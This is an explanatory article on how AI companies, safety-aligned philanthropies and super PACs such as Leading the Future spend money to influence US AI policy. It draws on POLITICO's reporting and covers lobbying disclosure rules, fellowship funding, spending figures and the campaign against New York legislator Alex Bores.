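# POLITICO's coverage of AI lobbying and AI super PACs

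## How AI money reaches Washington, and how POLITICO reports on it

POLITICO is an American news organization that covers politics, lobbying and public policy. Since 2023 it has reported on the people and organizations that spend money to influence US government policy on artificial intelligence. Some are AI developers, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). Others are philanthropies and advocacy groups that want rules to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. These safety-aligned groups differ a good deal in who funds them, which party they work with and which law they want.

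Election money arrived later. Leading the Future, a network backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and others, launched in August 2025. Its main opponent is Public First, which former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded the same year to back candidates who favor AI safeguards.

### What the money is for

Most of this spending stems from a dispute over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Leading the Future wants one light federal law to replace state rules on AI. Supporters of this approach argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American developers, especially small ones, while Chinese competitors carry on. Opponents answer that Congress has talked about AI for years and passed little, so overriding state laws such as New York's RAISE Act would leave almost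 nothing in their place. They want state rules to stay until Congress passes strong ones. Compromise is possible, since Congress could set minimum rules that states may exceed, and some supporters of strict rules would accept full preemption if the federal law were strict enough.

### Lobbying

Lobbying is the oldest of the three channels and has the most regular paperwork. Under the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), an organization with in-house lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter. A person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one contact with a covered official and lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of their working time for the client over three months.

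Every registrant then files a federal lobbying disclosure, a quarterly report of what it spent on lobbying the federal government or earned from it. The report is due with the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate about 20 days after the quarter ends, and anyone can look it up in the *Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) Reports* database. The registrant picks general issue areas from a list of codes, describes the specific issues and bills, names the lobbyists who worked on them, and marks which chambers and agencies they contacted.

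The form has no line for the client's position, so a company that lobbied to kill a bill and one that lobbied to pass it can file identical reports. Filers also do not identify the individual officials they met, according to training slides from the law firm Skadden, and they don't have to report whether the lobbying worked. A reporter who writes that a company "lobbied against" a bill therefore learned the company's position elsewhere, such as from a source, a leaked memo or a public letter.

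Filers estimate the dollar total in good faith, round amounts of $5,000 or more to the nearest $10,000, and choose between two ways of counting. Under the lobbying law's own method, an organization leaves out what it pays to place advertising, even ads that urge citizens to call their representatives. An organization that uses the tax code's definitions instead must include what it spends on lobbying state and local officials. This matters for AI because much of the fight is over state bills. A company that used the tax code's definitions and campaigned hard in Sacramento or Albany could report a higher "federal" total than a rival that did the same but used the lobbying law's method.

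Adding up lobbying reports can also count the same money twice, because an organization's own total should already include its payments to outside firms, which file their own reports. Each quarterly report gives a single total, with no breakdown by issue. Bloomberg Law, in *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), put AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million. Such a figure depends heavily on how spending is counted for companies such as Microsoft and Meta, which lobby on many issues besides AI.

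Lobbying filings can contain little detail, including those for POLITICO's owner, the German publisher Axel Springer. According to Legis1, a firm that sells data on Congress, Axel Springer reported $110,000 of in-house lobbying for the first quarter of 2026 but listed no specific issue. In earlier quarters, its lobbyist had listed copyright and AI, specifically fair compensation for the use of journalism. Its two outside firms listed only "copyright issues." The Clerk of the House tells filers that even a bill number alone is inadequate, because the public should be able to identify the issue from the report. The US attorney for the District of Columbia, not the Clerk, is responsible for enforcing the law.

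Funding that the disclosure rules don't cover at all may matter more for the safety-aligned groups. A foundation that donates to a lobbying nonprofit but doesn't help plan the lobbying does not have to appear on the nonprofit's report. The law also treats anyone "functioning in the capacity of an employee" in a congressional office as an official whom others lobby. A foundation-funded fellow in a senator's office would therefore seem to count as such an official, and the foundation's grant would not appear in any lobbying total. POLITICO's early reporting on AI money was largely about arrangements like these, which its reporters could not have found in lobbying disclosures.

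### Super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, a 2016 briefing for members of Congress, traces these committees to two court rulings in early 2010. In Citizens United v. FEC, the Supreme Court let corporations and unions spend their own funds on messages urging a candidate's election or defeat. Two months later, a federal appeals court held in SpeechNow.org v. FEC that the government could not cap contributions to committees that only spend independently of candidates. Supporters regard the result as a freedom to spend on political speech, while critics see it as a way around the contribution limits Congress wrote to prevent corruption.

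Super PACs spend most of their money on independent expenditures, which support or oppose a named candidate without coordinating with any campaign. Under the definition in the *Other filers* page of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers campaign finance law, the message must expressly call for the candidate's election or defeat. The FEC (2025) counted $4.43 billion of independent expenditures for the 2024 election cycle, including $2.72 billion by super PACs.

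The FEC has made exceptions to the ban on coordination, which bars a super PAC and a candidate from sharing certain information about strategy or timing. *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025), a report by the Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules, lists one decision that lets candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid door-to-door canvassing and another that lets them do so on text messages asking for donations.

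A super PAC registers with the FEC and must report its spending sooner than its donors. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes federal statutes, a committee has 48 hours to report independent expenditures of $10,000 or more and, in the last stretch before an election, 24 hours to report $1,000 or more. In an election year it names its donors monthly or quarterly, with extra reports around elections for quarterly filers. In an off year it may file only every six months, so a committee that started in August 2025, as Leading the Future did, could wait until the end of January 2026 to name any donors. A quarterly filer's last report before a primary covers gifts only through the twentieth day before the vote, so the public doesn't learn of later gifts until after the vote.

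A super PAC must report its donors, but the Congressional Research Service cautions that these reports do not always reveal where the money originally came from. The listed donor may be a company or a nonprofit with donors of its own.

A committee also does not have to tell the FEC why it supports or opposes a candidate. It reports only the candidate, the amount, and whether the spending was for or against. Its ads do not have to mention AI, even if AI is the whole reason for buying them. To establish that an ad was motivated by AI policy, a reporter needs the committee's public statements or people who will talk. Networks usually contain several committees with different names and separate filings, so anyone who only adds up receipts can mistake transfers between them for new money.

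### 501(c)(4) nonprofits

A 501(c)(4) is a US nonprofit that generally does not have to name its donors publicly. It is named after the section of the tax code that covers "social welfare" organizations. It can lobby without limit and take part in elections as long as politics is not its main activity. Both AI networks include a 501(c)(4), such as Public First Action in the Public First network.

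These groups file an annual tax return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The public version lists the group's revenue, spending, leaders' salaries and grants to other organizations, but not its donors' names. In 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service, these groups still had to tell the IRS confidentially who had given $5,000 or more. A Treasury rule ended that requirement in 2020. With an extension, a group that keeps its books by calendar year can file its 2026 return as late as November 2027, a year after the election.

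A 501(c)(4) is also subject to the other two systems when it lobbies or makes independent expenditures. If it employs lobbyists and passes the threshold, it files quarterly lobbying reports. If it spends more than $250 in a year on independent expenditures, it reports them to the FEC, along with certain contributors. The rules on which contributors it must report changed after a court case, CREW v. FEC, and the FEC explained the new requirements in *Independent expenditure reporting guidance for persons other than political committees*.

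In the 2024 cycle, individuals and organizations other than political committees reported only $86 million of independent expenditures, about 2 percent of the total in the FEC's count. A nonprofit can try to affect a race less visibly by giving money to a super PAC or by running ads that praise or attack a politician's record on an issue without asking for a vote. Such ads mostly fall outside FEC reporting unless they air close to an election.

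Suppose a donor gives $5 million to a 501(c)(4), which later gives $5 million to a super PAC. The super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor, accurately and on time, and the nonprofit reports the grant on its tax return a year or more later. No public record names the original donor. Federal law forbids giving in another person's name, but proving a violation would require showing that the nonprofit was merely a pass-through. Donors can name themselves, as Anthropic did when it announced its gift to Public First Action. Otherwise, reporters have to identify the donor, usually by relying on anonymous sources.

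### The publication and its owner

POLITICO reaches different readers through several publications. Its main website is free, and POLITICO Magazine, now online only, runs long features. The POLITICO Influence newsletter covers the lobbying business, while Morning Tech and Digital Future Daily have covered technology policy. POLITICO Pro, which started in 2010, sells detailed policy news by subject to organizations that need it for work. Subscriptions run from the high four figures to six figures a year, and by 2015 Pro brought in about half of the company's revenue. The federal government alone paid about $8 million for Pro and other POLITICO services in fiscal 2024. A good part of POLITICO's income therefore comes from the people and institutions it covers, which helps explain its access and its interest in who hired whom.

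The most important writers on the AI story are Brendan Bordelon and Nancy Scola. Bordelon covers the technology industry's lobbying and influence in Washington and wrote the early articles on philanthropic money in AI policy. Scola writes longer pieces on technology and politics for POLITICO's magazine.

Other newsrooms broke much of this story. The Wall Street Journal, for example, first reported the launch of Leading the Future, and Bloomberg Law was mapping the same connections among companies, lobbyists and campaign money in May 2026. POLITICO often followed with more detail, and sometimes it only relayed a competitor's findings.

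POLITICO's owner, Axel Springer, has done business with OpenAI, one of the main subjects of this coverage. Axel Springer bought POLITICO in 2021 for more than $1 billion and announced a partnership with OpenAI on December 13, 2023. According to OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023), ChatGPT would give users summaries of selected articles from POLITICO and other Axel Springer titles, including normally paywalled ones, with attribution and links. OpenAI would also use Axel Springer's journalism to train its models.

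The announcement gave no price. *OpenAI to pay Axel Springer SE tens of millions to use news*, a Bloomberg story by Cullen and Davalos, put it at tens of millions of euros over three years, citing one unnamed person. Axel Springer has other AI partners. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) lists an April 2024 deal in which Axel Springer and Microsoft, a major backer of OpenAI, expanded their partnership and extended their advertising technology work to POLITICO in the United States.

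The deal alone is weak evidence that POLITICO would go easy on OpenAI, or go harder on the safety-aligned groups that want OpenAI regulated. Bordelon's first big article on those groups came out in October 2023, two months before the deal was announced, though the companies may well have been talking by then. Axel Springer also has interests that conflict with those of AI developers. It lobbies Congress over what they should pay for journalism, and Legis1 reports that Axel Springer companies were among 14 publishers that sued the AI developer Cohere for copyright infringement in February 2025. The union representing POLITICO's journalists took the company to arbitration over AI products it had introduced, and in 2025 the arbitrator ruled that POLITICO had broken the safeguards in their contract.

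If the OpenAI agreement lasts three years, as Bloomberg's source said, it expires around now. *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), which the public relations trade site Everything-PR updated on November 26, 2026, includes the 2023 deal but no renewal.

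## Federal lobbying by safety groups and AI companies, 2023 to 2026

### Fellows in congressional offices

POLITICO published its first big investigation of AI money in October 2023. Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy is a foundation that spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

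The story's best evidence was where the fellows worked, which Lazzaro (2023) detailed for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running Congress's inquiry into how to regulate AI, and his three main partners, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing AI developers and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two committees helping to write AI rules.

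All of this was legal, since the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover such salaries. The story centered on a fellowship program run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and places them in government. Bordelon connected both organizations to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Many effective altruists consider catastrophe from advanced AI one of the world's most pressing problems.

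Critics in the story saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The critics also feared that talk of long-term risk would distract Congress from rules that would bind tech companies sooner. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," she told POLITICO, in a passage that The New American, a conservative magazine, reprinted.

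Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon. He said Horizon's founders had initially run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He also denied that the foundation had any say in screening, training or placing fellows. That answers the suggestion that Open Philanthropy was choosing staff for senators, but Horizon still relied on the foundation's money, and a foundation can influence a program just by choosing to fund it over another.

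The fellows' effect on policy is harder to establish. Senators chose to take them, and an office already drafting AI bills has the most use for a free AI expert. Fellows would therefore have ended up near Schumer's group even if they influenced nothing. The licensing idea also had other backers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended a licensing agency at a public hearing of Blumenthal's subcommittee that May.

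Young is probably the most useful case. His office had a fellow in October 2023, and by May 2024 he was telling POLITICO that the more people learned about AI models, the more comfortable they were with the steps the government had already taken. If the fellow was meant to alarm him about AI, it didn't work very well. Fellows could still matter in smaller ways, such as by suggesting which experts a senator should meet or how a bill should define its terms. A proper test would compare offices that got a fellow with similar offices that asked for one and didn't get one, but nobody seems to have done that.

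Lazzaro drew a stronger conclusion than this evidence supports, calling the influence covert and treating it as a lesson about the commercial motives behind AI rules. Moskovitz's Anthropic stake gives that reading some basis. But sincere belief in AI risk would also explain the foundation's interest in it, and the list of fellows fits both explanations equally well.

### The first registered lobbyists for AI safety

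Safety-aligned groups did little direct lobbying until late 2023, when two nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, registered their first lobbyists. Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* reported in early 2024 that each had spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. Their funders included Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs.

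The Center for AI Policy wanted a law that would make AI developers liable for severe harms, require permits for high-risk systems, and let regulators pause AI projects in a clear emergency. Critics told POLITICO that the campaign was a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition. They said it would raise barriers for smaller companies and pull attention away from job losses and discrimination.

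The charge about regulation is odd, since permits, liability and emergency shutdowns would be about the heaviest rules anyone had proposed for the industry. The charge about competition is more serious. Getting a permit costs a startup roughly as much as it costs Google, which is a much larger share of the startup's budget. How much that matters depends on where the law sets the threshold for "high-risk." A threshold that only the largest models reach would exempt nearly every startup.

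Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, answered in an email that the risks of AI "remain neglected" and that the technology was outpacing efforts to address them. He did not address the point about small companies.

These two small nonprofits together spent nearly $200,000 on lobbying in one quarter, a faster rate than OpenAI, which reported $260,000 for the whole of 2023. But Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's figures, or about $17 million a quarter. Most of the philanthropic money was also going elsewhere. Bordelon noted in the same article that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that helped draft President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

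People who work on severe AI risk tend to object to words like "doomsayer." A doomsayer predicts disaster, while these groups were asking Congress to prevent one, which would make little sense if they thought it was inevitable. The label also suggests a fringe, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement the Center for AI Safety is best known for, a single sentence from May 2023 that calls for treating extinction risk from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bordelon may not have chosen the word, since editors usually write the headlines, and the article itself used the milder phrase "alleged extinction risk."

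### The industry's counter-campaign

In May 2024 Bordelon reported that opponents of strict AI rules were gaining ground in Washington. IBM and Meta led a loosely coordinated campaign that also included the chipmaker Nvidia, some AI startups, the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch and Andreessen Horowitz, which later helped fund Leading the Future. They argued that AI was much more a business opportunity than a threat to human existence, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

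Some of the biggest tech companies were paying to discredit talk of extinction, which complicates the smokescreen theory that such talk protects them from regulation. One explanation is that the industry had split. Meta and IBM release models that anyone can download and modify, and a licensing system could make that difficult or impossible. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on their own servers and would find it easier to comply with a license. Raji's argument could be right about the companies that sell access to closed models and still be wrong about the industry as a whole.

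POLITICO claimed the campaign had already caused key lawmakers to tone down their warnings. Its main examples were the two chairs of the House AI task force. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had described himself in 2023 as "freaked out" by advanced AI and called for regulation. A year later he was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down, and told POLITICO, "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm." Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had talked with IBM and its allies for months, called licensing "the wrong path" and said colleagues no longer expected "an army of evil robots."

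Inferring influence from lobbying is about as shaky here as it was with the fellows. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI and was already telling reporters in early 2023 that evil robots were the wrong thing to worry about, so IBM may have found a lawmaker who agreed with it. Lieu did change position, but said this was because the other side hadn't named a specific harm. After reading the article, some people who worry about AI risk conceded that their side had been too vague.

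At least one effective altruist had a different complaint, that Bordelon treated industry lobbying as business as usual and philanthropy as something weird and possibly sinister. The headlines give this some support, but the reporting was more even. Bordelon described a "powerful influence network" around Open Philanthropy in October 2023, and used the similarly unflattering "influence web" for IBM and Meta's campaign in May 2024. A month before the fellowship story, Bordelon (2023) had already reported that software lobbyists were helping shape California's main AI bill and were talking with legislators in New York, Massachusetts and Illinois before anyone there had introduced one. In November 2023 Bordelon and Hailey Fuchs described AI policy as a "goldmine" for lobbyists, in a story that Public Citizen's *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* cites.

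### What OpenAI and Anthropic spent

Lobbying on AI had by then become common well beyond the tech industry. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, from September 2024, reports that 460 organizations lobbied on AI in 2023, nearly three times as many as in 2022, according to the research group OpenSecrets. The number barely changed in 2024. After that, spending grew instead, and it grew fastest at the companies that make the leading models.

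The totals below come from federal lobbying disclosures as outlets other than POLITICO reported them. They are in millions of dollars.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.26 | 0.28 (disputed) |
| 2024 | 1.76 | 0.72 |
| 2025 | 0.56 in the first quarter alone | 3.1, including 0.36 in the first quarter |
| January–March 2026 | 1.02 | 1.56 |
| April–June 2026 | 1.20 | 1.97 |

OpenAI spent more on federal lobbying than Anthropic in 2024 and early 2025. Anthropic's spending more than quadrupled between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when it outspent OpenAI, as Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported. Both companies set another record in the second quarter, according to Quartz (2026), which credits CNBC for its figures. By the end of June, Anthropic had spent more than in all of 2025.

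Sources differ on how much Anthropic spent on lobbying in 2023. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $210,000, while the usual figure is $280,000. It also says that Anthropic spent just over $5.1 million from 2023 to the end of 2025, but the yearly totals in the table add up to about $4.1 million. The difference is close to what the Examiner says Anthropic paid its outside lobbying firms, so the newspaper may have counted those fees twice. The article also calls quarterly sums "monthly," so the $280,000 figure for 2023 is probably more reliable.

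OpenAI and Anthropic still spend much less on lobbying than the largest tech companies. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which relies on Bloomberg's figures. Amazon spent $17.89 million, Google's parent Alphabet $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million. Anthropic spent about an eighth as much as Meta in 2025, but about a third as much in the second quarter of 2026. Much of Meta's lobbying has little to do with AI, though, and its spending has stopped growing. Meta reported spending $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $5.99 million in the second. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported for Semafor that it spent $5.9 million in the third, the most of any Big Tech company. Its total for the nine months was about $19 million, slightly below its 2025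 pace.

Spending totals also understate how many people lobby for AI companies. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Issue One, which advocates tighter rules on money in politics, counted 324 for the same six companies a quarter later. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbying firms reported $37.2 million in AI-related earnings from all clients for the last quarter of 2025, up 38 percent from a year earlier.

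### What the companies lobbied on, and what they got

Anthropic's lobbying disclosures list a mix of issues, many of which concern the company's own business with the government. The company has supported some AI regulation, and it probably spent some of its growing lobbying budget arguing for safety rules.

Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending first exceeded $1 million in the third quarter of 2025, when it lobbied on President Trump's executive orders about data centers, AI in education and "woke AI." Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that Anthropic also listed export controls and the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make US chipmakers offer their chips to American buyers before foreign ones. In 2026 the company had disputes with the government for which it would have needed lobbyists whatever it thought about AI risk. Early that year it was fighting the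 Pentagon over how the military could use its models in classified settings, and its next disclosure listed Defense Department procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy." In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, and the company took its models offline while it negotiated. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that its lobbyists worked that quarter on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met with officials at the White House, Commerce and the Treasury.

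OpenAI's list was more conventional. It covered copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure in the first two quarters of 2026, and added privacy in the second. Meta and Google lobbied on children's online safety and copyright, while Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied on export rules for chips. By the third quarter, the AI developers were also lobbying on antitrust, Gold reported in October. The lists don't give the companies' positions, so they don't show which companies wanted more or less regulation.

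Lobbying results don't closely match spending. In 2025 OpenAI and Google supported a provision in Trump's tax and spending bill that would have blocked most state AI laws, while Anthropic opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Washington Examiner gives Anthropic's lobbyists some of the credit, but one company's lobbyists couldn't have produced such a lopsided vote alone. Anthropic had reported only $360,000 of lobbying for the first quarter of that year, and Republican governors and state attorneys general had also campaigned against the provision.

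Nvidia better supports the view that lobbying works. It spent seven times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2024, and the White House reversed its ban on selling certain advanced AI chips to China. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* describes such changes as rewards for the big spenders. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also had direct access to Trump, and the administration had its own reasons for wanting American chips to dominate abroad. Anthropic fits this view less well, since it was spending more than ever on lobbying when the Commerce Department restricted its models.

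Lobbying may have its greatest effect when it keeps bills from passing. Lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC News in 2024 that the industry's campaign had succeeded, and pointed to the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI. Lobbyists have an interest in taking credit for that. Congress also fails to pass most bills, including many that no company opposes, so a stalled AI bill is weak evidence by itself that lobbying worked. The evidence would be stronger if a bill had the votes to pass and then lost them after a lobbying campaign. The closest example in POLITICO's reporting from these years is Lieu's change of mind, which concerned one member's views before any bill had come to a vote.

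In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, repeated from the political right Raji's 2023 accusation that safety rules would serve the companies asking for them. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the rush of state AI bills. Anthropic's stated view was that the country couldn't afford to wait for Congress to act. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Sacks with a post about how much the company had cooperated with the administration. The lobbying disclosures don't settle whether the accusation is true. Export controls on chips hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but someone who feared a reckless race with China would also support them. Lobbying totals also leave out Anthropic's largest political expense, the $20 million it gave to Public First Action, which went toward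 elections.

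## Leading the Future and its campaign against Alex Bores

The Leading the Future network had been raising money for six months and had picked its first opponent, Alex Bores, by the time Anthropic funded a response to it. POLITICO Magazine covered Bores in March, while he was still running for Congress, in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (Scola, 2026). In July, a month after he lost, the magazine profiled the two operatives behind the campaign against him in *Big Tech's Money Men Don't Care About the Backlash*.

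### The network and its model

The operatives are Josh Vlasto, a Democrat, and Zac Moffatt, a Republican. Vlasto was Chuck Schumer's press secretary and later chief of staff to then-Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. Moffatt worked on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign and founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm.

Leading the Future, the network's main super PAC, raises the money and passes most of it to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. By late April 2026, it had reported no independent expenditures of its own, according to a complaint that Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed with the FEC. The network also includes a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which Nathan Leamer directs. In 2025, the nonprofit and the super PAC ran a $10 million campaign for preemption.

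Having two arms lets the network tailor its ads to each party's voters. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found a Think Big ad that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and an American Mission ad that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior." Neither ad mentioned AI. Public First's super PACs did the same for their own candidates.

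Leading the Future copied this approach from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. Vlasto is also Fairshake's spokesman, and Andreessen Horowitz was among its largest donors, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported for Fortune. Fairshake built a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who wanted strict crypto rules and support friendly ones in both parties. In 2024 it spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and helped defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Congress then passed a major bill on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value.

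Fairshake's reputation may be bigger than its effect on elections. Brown was a Democrat running in a state that Donald Trump won by about 11 points, and Porter lost to Adam Schiff, who had far more money. But politicians considering crossing an industry can't tell how much Fairshake mattered in those races, so the threat of its spending can deter them even if its ads were ineffective.

### Pledges and receipts

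Leading the Future announced more than $100 million in commitments at its launch. Filings for 2025 showed that the super PAC and its affiliates had received $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Nearly all of it came from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife, Anna, who gave $12.5 million each. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000, a company linked to Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale gave $250,000, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000.

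In April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million. But Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the main super PAC had taken in only $25 million in the first quarter, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. That brings the disclosed total to about $76 million.

Koltai and Campaign Legal Center both put the money received much higher, at $125 million, but that figure probably counts one firm's gifts twice. The complaint lists $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million from each founder. FEC rules can require a firm to attribute a gift to its owners, so the same dollars can appear under both the firm and its owners. The network's bank balance also fits the lower total. Koltai found that the main super PAC had paid out about $52 million by the fall. If it had received $125 million, it would have had about $73 million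 left, but the whole network had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept.

The network claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Unpaid pledges and undisclosed gifts to Build American AI could explain the gap between the network's announcements and its filings.

### OpenAI's role and the White House's irritation

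News stories often call Leading the Future OpenAI's super PAC. OpenAI disputes this, and the donor lists support its position, since they name the Brockmans and not the company. In February 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told employees that the company would not fund super PACs or 501(c)(4)s. OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending, Hadas Gold reported for CNN in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*. On June 1 OpenAI added that the Brockmans had acted personally and that the company neither directed the network nor had any insight into its operations.

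Lehane advised the people who set up the network, though OpenAI says he has no current involvement. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that people in AI policy circles believed Lehane had picked Vlasto to help lead it. Neither OpenAI nor the network denied this when asked. Leamer told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, and later that "the corporate funders all have a say." The network's spokesman replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI.

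Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. That would fit the filings, but it would also mean that the head of the network's own nonprofit didn't make the distinction OpenAI insists on. Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Leading the Future, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*.

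The network's views on regulation were close to those of David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, but in October 2025 NBC News reported that the White House was irritated with Leading the Future, under a headline that quoted the phrase "slap in the face." The group planned to help elect AI-friendly Democrats as well as Republicans, which was awkward for Trump as he tried to keep Republican control of Congress. The Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future and, in the same year, another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*. By April 2026 Sacks was backing a separate group, Innovation Council Action, which planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda.

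### The RAISE Act and the first target

Alex Bores worked at the data analytics company Palantir from 2014 to 2019, earned a master's degree in computer science, and won a seat in the New York State Assembly in 2022. He then wrote the RAISE Act, a bill meant to prevent AI from causing catastrophic harm, which he defined as more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The bill required major AI developers to run safety checks and publish the results.

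Scola reports that Bores went over drafts of the bill with people in the industry, to the dismay of some allies, and dropped several of the requirements the industry disliked most, including third-party audits. The legislature passed the bill by huge margins in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul later signed a weaker version, closer to California's law, with lighter reporting requirements and smaller penalties.

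In September 2025 Representative Jerry Nadler announced his retirement, and Bores entered the Democratic primary for Nadler's Manhattan seat. In November Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. It called his bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the AI race.

In December, while Hochul was considering changes to the RAISE Act, the network released its first ad, a 42-second spot that said the bill would crush innovation, eliminate New York jobs and fail to keep people safe. Bores had expected the network to avoid AI in its ads, because polls showed that voters favored regulating it.

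The second ad, about six weeks later, was closer to what Bores had predicted. It said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE," the federal immigration enforcement agency. ICE raids and a fatal shooting by its agents in Minnesota were leading the news at the time. Bores had helped manage Palantir's partnerships with the federal government during his last year and a half there. He says he never worked on the ICE contract and quit because he objected to it. The ad did not mention that Lonsdale, one of the network's founding backers, had co-founded Palantir.

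Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter alleging false statements, but the group didn't back down, City & State reported. By then, Think Big had reported spending $326,000 on the Palantir ad, compared with nearly $120,000 on the first ad. In February the network released another ad, about Palantir employees donating to his campaign.

Bores also tried to use the attacks to his advantage. He said he forwarded the group's threats to his constituents, and he thought the attention helped him stand out from more than half a dozen other candidates. Nu Wexler, a communications consultant who had worked for Google and Facebook, agreed that the attention had raised his profile but warned that it would be a net loss if the ads led to his defeat.

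### Vlasto's reasons and the deterrence theory

Vlasto told Scola that the first ad was meant to show Bores as an "outlier" from a bipartisan consensus and part of a "doomer" ecosystem tied to effective altruism. One ad showed a news story about a fundraiser Bores had co-hosted, then a picture of Sam Bankman-Fried, the imprisoned cryptocurrency executive who had funded effective altruist causes. Bores did have support from that ecosystem. In the last quarter of 2025, he raised about $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups and $364,000 from employees of major AI labs. But Bankman-Fried's fraud has no bearing on whether AI developers should publish safety tests.

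Vlasto explained the Palantir ad by saying that immigration enforcement was a potent issue in a Democratic primary and that the group would run whatever campaign was most effective.

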